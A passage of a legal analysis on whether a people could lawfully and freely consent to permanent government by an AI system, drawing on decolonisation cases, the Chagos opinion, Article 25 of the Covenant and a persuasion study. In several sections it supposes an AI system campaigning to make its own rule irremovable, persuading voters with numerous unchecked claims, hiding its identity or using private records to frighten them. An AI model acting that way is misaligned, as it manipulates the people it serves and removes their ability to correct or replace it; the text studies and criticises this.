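This case is the clearest evidence that a choice of status can be final. Islanders repeatedly asked the United Nations mission sent to observe the vote whether they could opt out of integration after ten years. The mission replied that if they voted for integration, the act of self-determination could not be repeated. Australia had been less direct in its explanatory paper. It noted that a freely associated people could change its arrangements, but when it described integration, it did not say whether that choice was permanent.

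The chairman of the islands' council also worried that the United Nations would stop visiting, and asked for a mission every two years. After the vote, an Australian official answered that further visits would suggest the act of self-determination was incomplete. The islanders could now take their concerns to Australian ministers and members of parliament instead. When the mission asked for a written guarantee to the community against the forced purchase of its land, a minister replied that the government could buy any land in Australia for good reason and on just terms, subject to appeal to the High Court. The islanders would have the same protection as other Australians, with no special protection as a people.

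The UN General Assembly's *Question of the Cocos (Keeling) Islands* (1984), adopted without a vote, accepted that the islanders had exercised their right to self-determination and that Australia could stop reporting on them. It also noted "with satisfaction" the mission's observations, which included the answer about opting out. This is only weak approval of the answer, because the mission had gone to observe a referendum and the resolution does not itself address whether integration is permanent.

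### Whether integration ends the right

Legal scholars disagree about whether integration can be reversed. Hillebrink reports that Crawford and Antonio Cassese, another leading authority on self-determination, regarded integration as final in international law, while Michla Pomerance thought that every alternative to independence could be reversed. States never explicitly settled the matter. Morocco and Tunisia, which both warned against integration in 1960, assumed that it was permanent. Morocco called it "an indissoluble marriage and an irrevocable procedure", and Tunisia feared that a rigged election might sanction it for all time.

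The argument for treating integration as final is that the territory becomes part of a State's domestic affairs, in which the Charter generally forbids the United Nations to intervene, so its people lose any international right to choose another status on their own. However, the Assembly's 1960 declaration on colonial independence applies to every territory that has not yet become independent, and the drafters of the Covenants seem to have agreed that self-determination was permanent. Hillebrink suggests that both positions could be right, since integration might end a State's duty to report on a territory without ending the people's right to self-determination. He concedes that there is too little practice to confirm or refute this.

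In 1953, the Assembly listed factors in Resolution 742 for judging whether a territory governed itself. One was that an integrated people should remain free to "modify this status through the expression of their will by democratic means". The Assembly approved Greenland's integration the next year as complying with that resolution, so it may have assumed that Greenlanders could change their minds. Another explanation, from Hillebrink, is that States had not yet clearly separated integration from association.

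Alaska and Hawaii are harder to explain in this way. The list still existed in 1959, but approval was unanimous even though American law plainly gave neither state a right to leave. The committee may have accepted the loss of exit or simply not thought about it. The precedent for a one-way choice therefore consists mainly of these two states and one community of 261 voters who were told that they could not choose again. That is enough to refute the claim that a lawful choice of status must always come with a guaranteed exit, but it is a narrow basis for any broader rule.

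### How Greenland reopened its choice

Greenland shows that a people can recover a choice that integration seemed to have closed. It gained home rule in 1979, and about three quarters of voters approved wider self-government in a 2008 referendum. In 2009 Denmark's parliament passed the Self-Government Act, which recognises Greenlanders as a people under international law with the right of self-determination. Section 21 leaves the decision on independence to them. If they choose it, their government must negotiate an agreement with Denmark, and Greenland's parliament, Greenland's voters and the Danish parliament must all approve that agreement.

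Greenlanders can thus start, but not complete, the process alone. They have less control over leaving than Cook Islanders, whose departure New Zealand has no vote on, but much more than Alaskans. Even before the Act, Hillebrink thought Greenland's relationship with Denmark looked more like association than integration.

By early 2026 Greenlanders had not called a vote under section 21. Most Greenlandic parties want independence eventually but disagree about how soon, and a Danish grant pays for roughly half of the government's budget. Pressure from the United States has also changed the debate. In January 2026, when President Trump was demanding the island, Prime Minister Jens-Frederik Nielsen said that if Greenland had to choose between the United States and Denmark at that moment, it would choose Denmark.

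Supporters of the middle position can point out that the Act *recognises* a right, which suggests that Denmark believed Greenlanders had never lost it. A sceptic could reply that Denmark was being generous, and that a less accommodating State could have refused. The case leaves this disagreement unresolved, because Denmark agreed and no court had to rule.

Greenlanders brought about the reopening by electing members of the Danish parliament, forming parties and persuading a government that cared about its reputation with voters at home and abroad. Hillebrink writes more generally that a democratic State would find it politically very difficult to hold an overseas territory whose majority wanted to leave. Tarnians under variant B would have no such government to persuade. They could only hope to persuade the AI system, and their constitution would forbid repeal even if they succeeded.

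### Newfoundland gives up its legislature

Newfoundland was a self-governing dominion of the British Empire with fewer than 300,000 people. It had borrowed heavily, partly to fight the First World War, and when fish prices collapsed in the Depression it could no longer pay its debts. By 1933 it owed about 100 million dollars, and interest took up well over half of the government's revenue. A riot at the legislature in April 1932 had brought down one government. The new prime minister, Frederick Alderdice, had promised during his campaign to consult the voters before any change to government by commission.

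Late in 1932 Alderdice warned that Newfoundland would default. Britain and Canada provided short-term help, and Britain appointed a royal commission under Lord Amulree to investigate. The commission blamed much of the trouble on corrupt and wasteful politicians. It recommended a rest from party politics, with Britain taking responsibility for the island's finances and appointed commissioners governing until it recovered. Tarnia's movement would recognise this reasoning, since it also wants a neutral administrator to replace politicians who have failed.

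At the end of 1933 Newfoundland's legislature asked the King to suspend the constitution. Alderdice did not hold the vote he had promised. The Commission of Government took over in February 1934. It consisted of the governor and six commissioners, three from Newfoundland and three from Britain. They made and carried out the laws, and they answered to the British government rather than to anyone in Newfoundland.

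The legislature had agreed on the basis of Britain's promise to restore responsible government, meaning a cabinet answerable to an elected legislature, once the island could support itself again and if the people of Newfoundland requested it. The promise did not define "self-supporting", so Britain would effectively decide when the island qualified. It also required a request from the people, who no longer had a legislature through which to make one.

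### What became of the promise

Newfoundland met the first condition sooner than expected. During the Second World War the United States and Canada built military bases there, which brought jobs and tax revenue. By the early 1940s the Commission was running surpluses and lending money to Britain. But Britain postponed any constitutional change until after the war.

In December 1945 the British government announced an elected National Convention, which would recommend options for a referendum. Newfoundlanders chose its 45 delegates in June 1946, in their first national election for fourteen years. No one under 35 had voted in one before. The Convention could only give advice. In January 1948 it voted 29 to 16 against putting union with Canada on the ballot, but Britain included it anyway.

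In Newfoundland's first referendum, on 3 June 1948, 44.6 per cent voted for responsible government, 41.1 per cent for union with Canada and 14.3 per cent for keeping the Commission. Since no option had a majority, a second referendum was held on 22 July without the Commission option, and union won with about 52 per cent. Newfoundland became a Canadian province on 31 March 1949 and elected a provincial legislature that May.

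It is still arguable whether Britain kept its word. Opponents of union argued that Britain had to restore responsible government first, and that an elected Newfoundland government could then negotiate with Canada if it wished. The wording supports them, because Britain promised to restore responsible government, not to offer it as one of three options. Britain's defenders can reply that restoration depended on a request, and that a narrow majority had requested something else. But Britain had set the timetable and the ballot, so it greatly influenced what Newfoundlanders could request.

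The main lesson for Tarnia is that the institution with the power to end a handover must keep meeting while the handover lasts. Newfoundland's arrangement was temporary by its own terms, but the people could not end it themselves because the legislature that had agreed to it had stopped sitting. Variant A avoids this problem only while parliament keeps meeting. A clause that resumed elections "when the economy recovers" would repeat Newfoundland's mistake, particularly if the AI system produced the economic statistics.

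Newfoundland also had an advantage that Tarnia might lack. Britain could dismiss the commissioners and had reasons to, since it was short of money after the war and did not want to support the island indefinitely. In variants A and B, no outside government would be responsible for the AI system and want to give up that responsibility. In variant C, an outside government would be responsible, but its company would be earning fees. These are inferences from a single case, and a world war greatly affected how it ended.

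### Whether equal votes made the loss acceptable

In 1934 Newfoundland gave up self-government for what was supposed to be a limited time. In 1949 it joined Canada with no provision for leaving, but it gained seven seats in the Canadian House of Commons and recovered an elected legislature of its own. The permanent arrangement gave Newfoundlanders more control over their government than the temporary one had. A people can therefore lose the right to leave without losing self-government, or the reverse.

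This distinction allows a lawyer to accept the integration cases while holding that no consent can validate a handover. She would argue that Alaskans and Cocos Islanders gave up a separate future but continued to take part in government, so they never surrendered what the norm protects. A defender of free choice would answer that exit is a valuable part of self-determination and that the law let these peoples give it up. Both describe the cases accurately, but they disagree about whether the people's share in the new State was a condition of giving up exit or merely accompanied it.

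The text of Resolution 1541 suggests that integration depends on equal treatment, and the General Assembly's handling of Portugal's colonies supports that reading. The Assembly refused to count them as integrated because their inhabitants plainly were not treated equally. In debates on such cases, many governments insisted that practice counted as much as constitutional texts. Hillebrink suggests that if a State later arbitrarily subordinated an integrated people, this might invalidate the integration and revive the territory's colonial status. If this is right, an integrated people loses its right to leave only for as long as it is treated equally.

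Integration on equal terms also required the larger State to accept new citizens with claims on its budget and seats in its parliament. In 1956 voters in Malta, then a British colony, approved integration with the United Kingdom by a large majority, though the main opposition party boycotted the vote. Britain abandoned the plan after seeing what it would cost to raise Maltese living standards to its own, and Malta became independent in 1964. An AI system has no citizens, so Tarnians could not integrate with it on these terms.

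A defender of variant B could object that the exchange was worth very little to a small people. The 261 Cocos voters joined an Australian electorate of nearly ten million, and no Australian government will ever depend on their votes. Since 1992 they have lived under many laws borrowed from the state of Western Australia, though they do not vote in its elections. If such a small share of power was enough to justify a permanent choice, it is not obvious why Tarnians should need any share.

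Integration does not preserve a people's control over its own affairs, as this objection shows, but an equal vote still helps a small community. Cocos Islanders vote for the federal parliament that decides which laws apply to them, and they can combine with other voters who have similar interests. Other Australians can also remove the government, whatever the islanders do. Under variant B nobody could remove the government, so a minority would lose even the protection it gets from other people's votes.

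The cases do not prove that an equal share is legally required. Portugal's colonies lacked both equality and a free vote, so the Assembly did not have to decide whether a free vote would have been enough. It has apparently never considered a people that freely and permanently chose to have no part in government. The United Nations generally leaves an integrated people's government to domestic law, but only after satisfying itself that the people would take part in that government. This condition weakens the argument that it should do the same for Tarnia, which someone could make if they hold that the peremptory rule does not cover a handover.

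Tarnia's movement might offer other benefits in place of votes, such as honest administration and better hospitals. Material benefits mattered in the Cocos Islands, where Australia promised new housing, social security and services at Australian levels within ten years, but those benefits came with the vote. Newfoundland received a financial rescue without votes in 1934, and even the officials who proposed that bargain expected it to end.

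## What makes a people's consent free and informed

Most of the arguments so far depend on whether Tarnians really agreed to the handover. Even a lawyer who thinks no consent can validate a handover would examine the vote, because a court that found the vote defective could reject the handover without deciding the harder question of whether a people can lawfully consent to one.

The International Court of Justice (2019) stated in its opinion on the Chagos Archipelago that a people's choice must express its "free and genuine will", whatever status it chooses. But the Court recalled that the General Assembly has some discretion over procedure, and that customary law does not prescribe one mechanism for every case. The Assembly has sometimes consulted nobody, either because it did not regard the inhabitants as a people or because it thought special circumstances made consultation unnecessary.

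Principle IX of Resolution 1541 comes closest to a list of requirements. It calls for universal suffrage and full knowledge, but it covers only colonies that integrate with a State. The other requirements have to be inferred from disputes over whether a people had agreed.

### Agreeing with whoever already governs

In September 1965, less than three years before Mauritius became independent, its Premier and other representatives agreed in London that Britain could detach the Chagos Archipelago. They asked Britain never to cede the islands to a third party and to return them eventually, and Britain accepted. Britain later cited this agreement as proof that Mauritius had consented.

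The Court rejected that argument mainly because Mauritius was a colony. A UN committee had reported at the time that the colony's constitution gave the people's representatives no real legislative or executive power. In the Court's view, there could be no international agreement when one party was under the authority of the other. Because Britain was splitting a colony to create a new one, the Court applied "heightened scrutiny" to the consent. It found that the consent was not a free and genuine expression of the people's will.

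Robinson thought that the Court should have described the pressure on the Mauritians in more detail. Before meeting the Premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, the British Prime Minister was advised by his private secretary that the object was "to frighten him with hope". Ramgoolam was to hope for independence and fear losing it if he was difficult about Chagos. The Prime Minister then told Ramgoolam that he could go home with or without independence. Robinson concluded that a leader in this position could not express his people's will. The Council of Ministers confirmed the agreement in November, but Robinson gave that little weight because the Governor had appointed its members.

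Robinson's objection requires evidence of threats, but the Court's would apply even without them because it rests on the power Britain already held. In variant B, Tarnians vote before the AI system governs them, so the Court's objection does not arise. But suppose Tarnia adopted variant A first and voted ten years later on whether to forbid repeal. By then the system would be paying pensions and directing the police. A court could reasonably apply the same heightened scrutiny to a vote that made the system's power permanent, although it would be extending a rule about colonies.

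Robinson also considered a 1966 agreement by which Britain made the islands available to the United States for defence purposes. He found no evidence that anyone had asked the people of Mauritius, including the Chagossians, about the base or the removal of the islanders, and he concluded that the agreement was void under Article 53. The Court did not rule on the agreement, but his reasoning would help an opponent of variant C if Tarnia's government signed the treaty without a vote.

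### Who has to be asked

The Netherlands gave up western New Guinea under a 1962 agreement, and Indonesia took over its administration the following year. The agreement promised an act of self-determination in which all adults could take part, in accordance with international practice. In 1969 Indonesia instead convened eight regional assemblies, with just over a thousand members for a population of some 800,000. It argued that the terrain and the people's limited education made a general vote impractical. The UN's representative, Fernando Ortiz Sanz, had suggested individual voting at least in the towns, but Indonesia refused. All eight assemblies chose without dissent to remain with Indonesia.

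Ortiz Sanz reported that the authorities had kept tight political control over the population. He avoided the words of the 1962 agreement and described the result as an act of free choice in accordance with Indonesian practice. In November 1969 the General Assembly took note of the outcome by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions. A proposal to give the territory another vote by 1975 failed.

This case is a poor precedent for arguing that the United Nations does not insist on a general vote and that Tarnia could therefore use an easier procedure. The United Nations took note of the result but did not approve it. The unanimity is also suspicious, because a thousand people who felt free to disagree about their country's future would hardly all have reached the same conclusion. The case does show that a defective process can have lasting effects, since Indonesia still governs the territory.

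Tarnia's movement might argue that government by AI is too technical for a general vote and that a panel of well-informed delegates should decide. A panel chosen by lot would at least be more independent than the assemblies of 1969. Ireland used such a citizens' assembly to study its abortion law in 2016 and 2017, but the whole electorate then voted on the constitutional change. It would suit Tarnia too to have a panel study the question and the whole electorate decide it.

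Western Sahara shows how hard it can be to define the electorate. Morocco has controlled most of the territory since Spain left in the 1970s, while the Polisario Front seeks independence. A UN peace plan promised a referendum on independence or integration with Morocco, and the Security Council set up a mission in 1991 to organise it. The referendum never took place because the parties disagreed about who was eligible to vote, according to *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026).

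The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a related problem when Polisario challenged fisheries and farming agreements that the EU and Morocco had made in 2019. According to the court's summary of its judgments, *Western Sahara* (2024), EU officials had consulted the territory's current inhabitants, most of whom do not belong to the people of Western Sahara. A large part of that people has lived in exile since the 1970s. The court held that the people had not consented and confirmed the annulment of the EU decisions approving the agreements.

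Tarnia's residents and its people are mostly the same group, so this problem would be smaller there. But a Tarnian who works abroad and means to return would lose her share in government along with everyone else, so the roll should include citizens abroad, at least those who keep a real connection with the country. Whether the indigenous people in the highlands must also consent separately is a further question.

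### Consent that nobody expressed

In the same judgments, the judges held that a people's consent to an agreement may be presumed if the agreement imposes no obligation on the people and gives it a "specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit" from the use of its natural resources. The benefit must also be proportional to that use. If these conditions are met, an objection from a movement that claims to represent the people does not by itself rebut the presumption. The EU's agreements failed the test because the people of Western Sahara received no payment for their resources.

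A Spanish law article, *El conflicto del Sahara Occidental de nuevo ante el Tribunal* (2025), criticises this reasoning as indeterminate and without a basis in existing international law. The criticism seems fair, because a benefit may give a people a good reason to agree but does not show that they did, particularly when their best-known representatives object.

In variant D, where nobody votes, the supplier could use the rule to argue that Tarnians' consent can be presumed because each ministry's system saved them money. But a system that sets taxes and criminal penalties imposes obligations on the people every day, so it fails the first condition. The judges were also dealing with trade in fish and farm produce, and nothing in their summary suggests that a people's consent to a new ruler could be presumed.

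### Which choices the ballot contains

In October 2025 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2797, which made Morocco's 2007 proposal for self-government under Moroccan sovereignty the new basis for talks on Western Sahara, according to the United Nations' *With 11 Members Voting in Favour, 3 Abstaining, Security Council Adopts Resolution* (2025). The Council recognised that "genuine autonomy could represent a most feasible outcome", while still calling for a solution that provides for the people's self-determination. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and Algeria did not take part in the vote. Algeria's delegate objected that the text prioritised one option and ignored Polisario's own proposals. South Korea, which supported the resolution, said it should not prejudge the talks.

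Human Rights Watch (2026) warned the following March that political expediency could override the Sahrawi people's right to self-determination. By the end of October 2026, the Security Council had failed to agree on renewing the UN mission. Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reports that an American draft changing the mission's mandate won 11 votes but Russia vetoed it, and that a Russian draft for a simple one-year renewal won three. The mission expired without holding its referendum. Morocco's foreign minister called the word "referendum" in the mission's name an anachronism. According to allAfrica's *Western Sahara*, the UN Secretary-General maintained that the mission's departure did not abolish the people's right to self-determination.

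The Council's preference for autonomy can be compatible with self-determination. If the people of Western Sahara chose autonomy over independence in a fair vote, they would have freely determined that status. The danger is that outsiders settle the terms first and leave the people only the choice to accept them or continue as before. Whoever writes the options strongly influences the result, which may be why the General Assembly monitors how administering States word the questions in such votes.

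Variant B has a fault of this kind. Its ballot offers either AI rule that cannot be repealed or continued deadlock. A Tarnian who wants the system but also wants the power to remove it must accept the ban on repeal or reject the system. She also cannot vote for a system that only advises ministers, or for electoral reform, which might end the deadlock with less sacrifice. Two separate questions, one on the system and one on the ban, would solve most of this. The Canadian judges required an unambiguous question in the Quebec case, and a Tarnian court that followed them could strike out the ban because nobody had voted on it separately.

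### How large a majority

In February 2006, 60 per cent of voters in Tokelau supported free association with New Zealand, less than the two-thirds that Tokelau's own assembly had required. The three atolls, which have about 1,500 inhabitants, voted again in October 2007. Support rose to 64.4 per cent, 16 votes short of the threshold.

International law did not impose Tokelau's two-thirds threshold. Resolution 1541 sets no figure, and Newfoundland joined Canada with about 52 per cent of the vote. The threshold did Tokelau's majority little harm, since supporters who narrowly missed it in 2006 could try again twenty months later.

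Tarnians who lost the vote in variant B could never try again. That is a good reason to require more than 60 per cent for a permanent handover, though no rule does. At 70 per cent turnout, a 60 per cent majority would be only 42 per cent of the electorate.

Repeated votes make the problem worse. Suppose the movement has a one-in-five chance of winning any referendum and may call one every few years. If the results are independent, its chance of winning at least one of five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Its opponents would have to win every time, because a single loss would be permanent. Requiring the movement to win twice, with an election in between, would remove much of this advantage.

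### The tests applied to variant B

These disputes suggest six tests for a valid vote. The right-hand column applies them to variant B as it stands.

| Test | What a sound vote needs | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Every adult member of the people votes individually | Probably passes if the roll is complete |
| Options | Voters can choose the system without the ban on repeal | Fails, because one ballot joins them |
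| Freedom from pressure | No threats, and no prior dependence on the future ruler | Depends on the campaign |
| Knowledge | Voters understand how their status will change | Passes on the law, doubtful on the system's conduct |
| Majority | Support is large and lasting enough for a permanent choice | Weak at 60 per cent in a single vote |
| Supervision | Independent observers can inspect the process and publish its faults | Fails unless Tarnia invites them |

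The tests do not have equal legal weight. Freedom from pressure has the best support, because the International Court of Justice has applied the requirement that a people's will be free and genuine. Universal suffrage and full knowledge rest on Principle IX and apply to Tarnia only by analogy. The larger majority is prudent, not legally required, and even Principle IX leaves UN supervision optional.

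Supervision also varies greatly in value. The United Nations had a representative in western New Guinea in 1969, but he could not make Indonesia hold a general vote. Observers in Tarnia would need access to the software that kept the voter roll or counted the ballots, and to whatever the AI system was telling voters. They would also need staff who could understand what they found. A mission experienced only in observing polling stations could report a quiet, orderly vote and miss the main source of pressure.

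### What full knowledge could mean

Voters never know exactly how a future government will behave. The Cocos Islanders knew in 1984 that they would live under Australian law, but they could not know what laws Australia would pass in 2010. Principle IX requires full knowledge of "the change in their status". On a narrow reading, Tarnia could meet this requirement with a leaflet explaining clearly that the system will make the laws, that nobody will be able to repeal the arrangement, and that elections will no longer change who governs.

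This reading is defensible, but it suits ordinary governments better than an AI system. People can accept uncertainty about a parliament because they can replace it and have a fair idea of how politicians behave. Tarnians would have little experience of a system with final political control, and they could not remove it if their expectations proved wrong. Hillebrink records a view, shared by some anti-colonial States, that a people may hand powers back to a former colonial ruler if it decides freely and is aware of the consequences. A people that knows only the legal form of a permanent handover is not aware of its consequences in any useful sense.

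A trial period would help by giving voters a record to judge. Tarnia could let the system govern one province or run the whole country for five years under a law that parliament could repeal. But a good record would not prove that the system would behave the same way once nobody could remove it. The trial might also make Tarnians dependent on the system before they voted, which would raise the difficulty that the Court found in the Chagos case.

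Updates are a harder problem. Suppose that Tarnians approve a system after two years of public testing, and the supplier replaces its underlying model eighteen months later. The new version may weigh economic growth against pensions differently, even if it keeps the old name, and voters knew nothing about it when they approved the system.

Tarnia could forbid updates, but then an ageing system with security flaws nobody could repair would govern it forever. It could allow updates that stay within a written specification, with independent testers checking them. This is more promising for routine repairs, but a specification as broad as "promote the public welfare" would exclude almost nothing, and the testers would hold great power. Or it could put every major update to a vote. Voters would then know what they were accepting each time, but they could also refuse, so the people would keep part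 of the control that variant B was supposed to remove.

If updates need no approval from anyone outside the system or its supplier, Tarnians have agreed in advance to whatever either of them later decides. That resembles the government that tells its neighbour to invade whenever it likes. The better view is that informed consent covers a system only within limits that voters could understand when they voted, and that changes beyond them need new consent. A handover that makes new consent impossible would then fail the knowledge test as soon as the system changed substantially.

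### When the future ruler joins the campaign

Nobody thinks an election is unfree just because candidates campaign for themselves. But an AI system could talk privately with every voter in Tarnia in the same week, which no candidate has ever been able to do, so its ability to persuade affects whether the vote is free.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

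The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were each paid for about eight hours of preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but they still moved opinion by 4.1 points less than it did. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of participants who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

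The advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to their sense that a partner had lied.

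In the final experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These results do not show that an AI system could win Tarnia's referendum. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, with little at stake. The experiments measured shifts on a 100-point scale rather than changes in votes. Each participant heard one persuader at a time, so the experiments did not test what happens when both sides have an equally capable AI.

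The effects also faded. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' was no longer detectable. This would be reassuring in an ordinary election, because voters who regret their choice can reverse it next time. In variant B, the campaign needs to persuade people only until polling day, because the ban on repeal would still bind them after the effect had worn off. Holding two votes at least a year apart would be sensible, although a system that kept talking to voters might renew its effect.

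A court would have to decide when such a campaign stops being free. Skill at persuasion should not be enough to invalidate consent, or the side with better speakers would always risk having its victory overturned in court. Concealment is a stronger ground, because a Tarnian who mistakes the system for a fellow citizen cannot allow for its interest in the result. One-sided access is another stronger ground, since, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that control these models could decide which positions the models will argue for. If the supplier's model wrote unlimited messages for the handover and refused to help its opponents, formal freedom of speech would not make the contest fair.

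The strictest rule would bar the system and its supplier from the campaign. This would be hard to enforce if Tarnians already used the same model for schoolwork and medical advice, and it would stop voters from questioning a system they might have to obey. Alternatively, both campaigns could question the system in a public session, with a complete record and independent fact-checking. This would inform voters without giving the system private access to each of them. The system should certainly have no access to tax or health records while it campaigns, because a voter is easier to frighten if her future ruler knows about her debts. Robinson objected to fright in the case of Mauritius.

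### What an opinion poll cannot show

A government might avoid these difficulties by pointing to polls that show wide support for AI rule. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing some of their national parliamentarians with an algorithm. About two thirds of Spanish respondents favoured the idea, and a similar share of British respondents opposed it. The survey is old by the standards of AI, and opinion may have changed a lot since, in either direction.

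Newer figures would have the same legal weakness. A poll respondent only reports an opinion, whereas a referendum voter knows that the result may bind her. Polls also tend to leave out the terms that matter most, such as who runs the system and whether anyone can remove it. A Spaniard who wants fewer politicians in parliament may only be expressing a low opinion of the current members, and has not agreed to abolish elections. European judges did not accept even an official consultation on Western Sahara as consent, because officials had asked the wrong group.

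Polls are still useful as evidence about a vote. If independent surveys found Tarnians evenly divided and the official count gave the system 95 per cent, observers would have good reason to look for pressure or fraud. Surveys taken a year later could show whether support had lasted, although under variant B Tarnians could not act on the results.

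## Whether an AI system can take the place of a State or of elected representatives

A free and informed vote would show that Tarnians agreed to the handover, but a court would still have to ask who gained power over them. In past cases of association and integration, that power always went to another State, which took on duties in return. In integration, the State also shared its vote with the people who joined it. An AI system has no vote to share, and it cannot sign a treaty or owe duties under international law.

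A lawyer can deal with this gap in two ways. She can identify the companies or governments that hold power through the system and ask what duties they owe Tarnia. Or she can treat the system as a substitute for Tarnia's parliament and ministers, in which case the rules on taking part in government in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights apply.

### Who would hold the power

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) suggests that power lies with whoever has effective control. If a program only applies rules that people gave it, those people hold the power and the program is their tool. But if the program learns its own behaviour, and works too fast and on too large a scale for its makers to control, it may hold power itself. Lazar adds that it could do so without being conscious or morally responsible.

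On this test, Tarnia's referendum might transfer power to someone not named on the ballot. The developer trains the model, and so influences how it weighs pensions against economic growth. The operator runs the computers and can change the system's instructions or cut off the service. A foreign State with authority over either company could order it to use these powers. In variant C a treaty makes that State's role obvious. But in variants A and B Tarnia might buy the same system under an ordinary commercial contract, and the foreign State would gain much the same control without signing anything.

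Lazar's example of such influence is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Before programs like it, no individual could influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. The head of the company that made COMPAS could influence them by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Tarnia's developer would have similar influence over the budget, the criminal law and the army.

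Tarnia could reduce its dependence by running the system on its own computers and employing engineers who could alter it. Power would then stay in the country, but a few dozen engineers might hold it unless they answered to parliament. If nobody could effectively control the system, Tarnians would have no company or government to hold to account for it.

Other States would be better protected. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a State is responsible for the conduct of its organs and of bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority. If the system unlawfully seized a neighbour's fishing boats, Tarnia would owe the neighbour compensation, even if no Tarnian had ordered the seizure or could have stopped it. Tarnians would therefore pay for decisions they had no part in making.

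### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 of the Civil and Political Covenant protects citizens against their own State, so it applies whether or not a foreign company is involved. The main guide to its meaning is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25* (1996), which does not bind States but carries considerable weight. Under the comment, "public affairs" covers legislative, executive and administrative power at every level of government, so Tarnia could not avoid Article 25 by describing the system as an administrator.

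Where citizens govern through representatives, Article 25 requires them to choose those representatives freely. The Committee also considers it implicit in the article that the representatives "do in fact exercise governmental power" and are accountable for it through elections. Rule by an AI system would be hard to reconcile with each of these requirements.

Article 25 also gives every citizen the right to stand for election. Even if Tarnians chose the system freely in the referendum, the vote did not respect that right, because the system was the only candidate on the ballot. Suppose that Tarnia instead held an election every four years between three systems from rival suppliers. Voters would then have a real choice and could vote out a system that failed. But this arrangement would still deny the right to be elected, because no citizen could win the office that made the laws.

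The requirement of real power creates a separate problem, because Tarnia could keep its parliament and hold regular elections while the system made every decision. Voters would then be governed by an AI system that is nobody's representative, rather than by the representatives they elected. In variant A, parliament keeps the important power to repeal the handover law, but a member who dislikes a new tax could only vote to remove the entire system.

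Accountability is weakest in variant B. The Committee considers periodic elections essential to ensure that government authority "continues to be based on the free expression of the will of electors", and a referendum that forbids repeal expresses that will only once. Variant A is better because voters can elect a parliament that will end the handover, but this is a crude form of accountability for thousands of separate decisions. A court could therefore find that variant A respects self-determination, because the people can undo it, but still breaches Article 25.

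The same document gives Tarnia's lawyer some support. In it, the Committee recognises that peoples have the right to choose the form of their constitution or government, and that citizens take part directly in public affairs when they change their constitution by referendum. But the Committee distinguishes self-determination from the rights in Article 25, which belong to individuals. Citizens must have an effective opportunity to use those rights "whatever form of constitution or government is in force". On this reading, the people may choose the form of government as long as citizens can still take part in it.

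The Committee also warns that nobody may interpret Article 25 as validating an act aimed at destroying the Covenant's rights. That makes it hard to defend a ban on all later political participation as an exercise of the right to participate. The comment's statement that "waiver of these rights is incompatible with article 25" helps Tarnia's opponents less than it seems to, because it concerns the secrecy of the vote and protection from coercion. It would stop a Tarnian from agreeing to let her employer watch her vote, but it does not settle whether voters can give up elections.

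Tarnia could not easily avoid its obligations by leaving the Covenant, which has no withdrawal clause. After North Korea tried to withdraw, the Committee took the position in 1997 that a State cannot do so. Tarnia could suspend Article 25 in an emergency that threatened the life of the nation, but only to the extent that the emergency strictly required. Years of parliamentary deadlock would hardly justify a suspension, and certainly not a permanent one.

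### Central banks, courts and a prince

Tarnia's movement could reply that democracies already let unelected people make important decisions. Central bankers set interest rates, which can put thousands of people out of work, and judges can strike down laws that an elected parliament passed. If Article 25 permits this, the movement might ask why it should forbid an AI system that decides more consistently than central bankers or judges do.

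Article 25 applies to unelected bodies such as central banks and courts. When the UN Human Rights Committee was drafting its comment, one member explained that public affairs involved all governmental bodies, not only parliaments. In her view, the central point was that citizens conduct these affairs directly or through representatives, in a way that is accountable to them. An unelected body can fit this description if elected representatives set its purpose and can change its powers. In a typical democracy, parliament writes the central bank's mandate, elected politicians choose its governor for a fixed term, and judges apply laws that parliament can amend.

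The European Central Bank is a harder case because voters in any one country have very little control over it. The EU's member States can change its main task, keeping prices stable, only by amending a treaty, which all of them must ratify. Yet the bank cannot raise income tax or command an army, and a country that finds the arrangement intolerable can leave the EU.

Liechtenstein is an example of a people choosing to give more power to a ruler it does not elect. In March 2003, about 64 per cent of voters approved constitutional changes that strengthened their hereditary prince, who can veto laws and dismiss the government. But Liechtensteiners kept an elected parliament, and the same changes gave them a procedure for abolishing the monarchy. They have also kept the prince by choice, voting about three to one in 2012 against a proposal to limit his veto.

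The movement's reply therefore works only for a system with limited powers. If an AI system set interest rates under a mandate that parliament could rewrite, it would be hard to see why Article 25 should forbid this but allow a central bank to do the same. If the system had final political control, no elected body would be left to write or change the mandate.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closer than any other country to giving an AI system a place in government, at least in name. Its system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the State's website for public services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the government's figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

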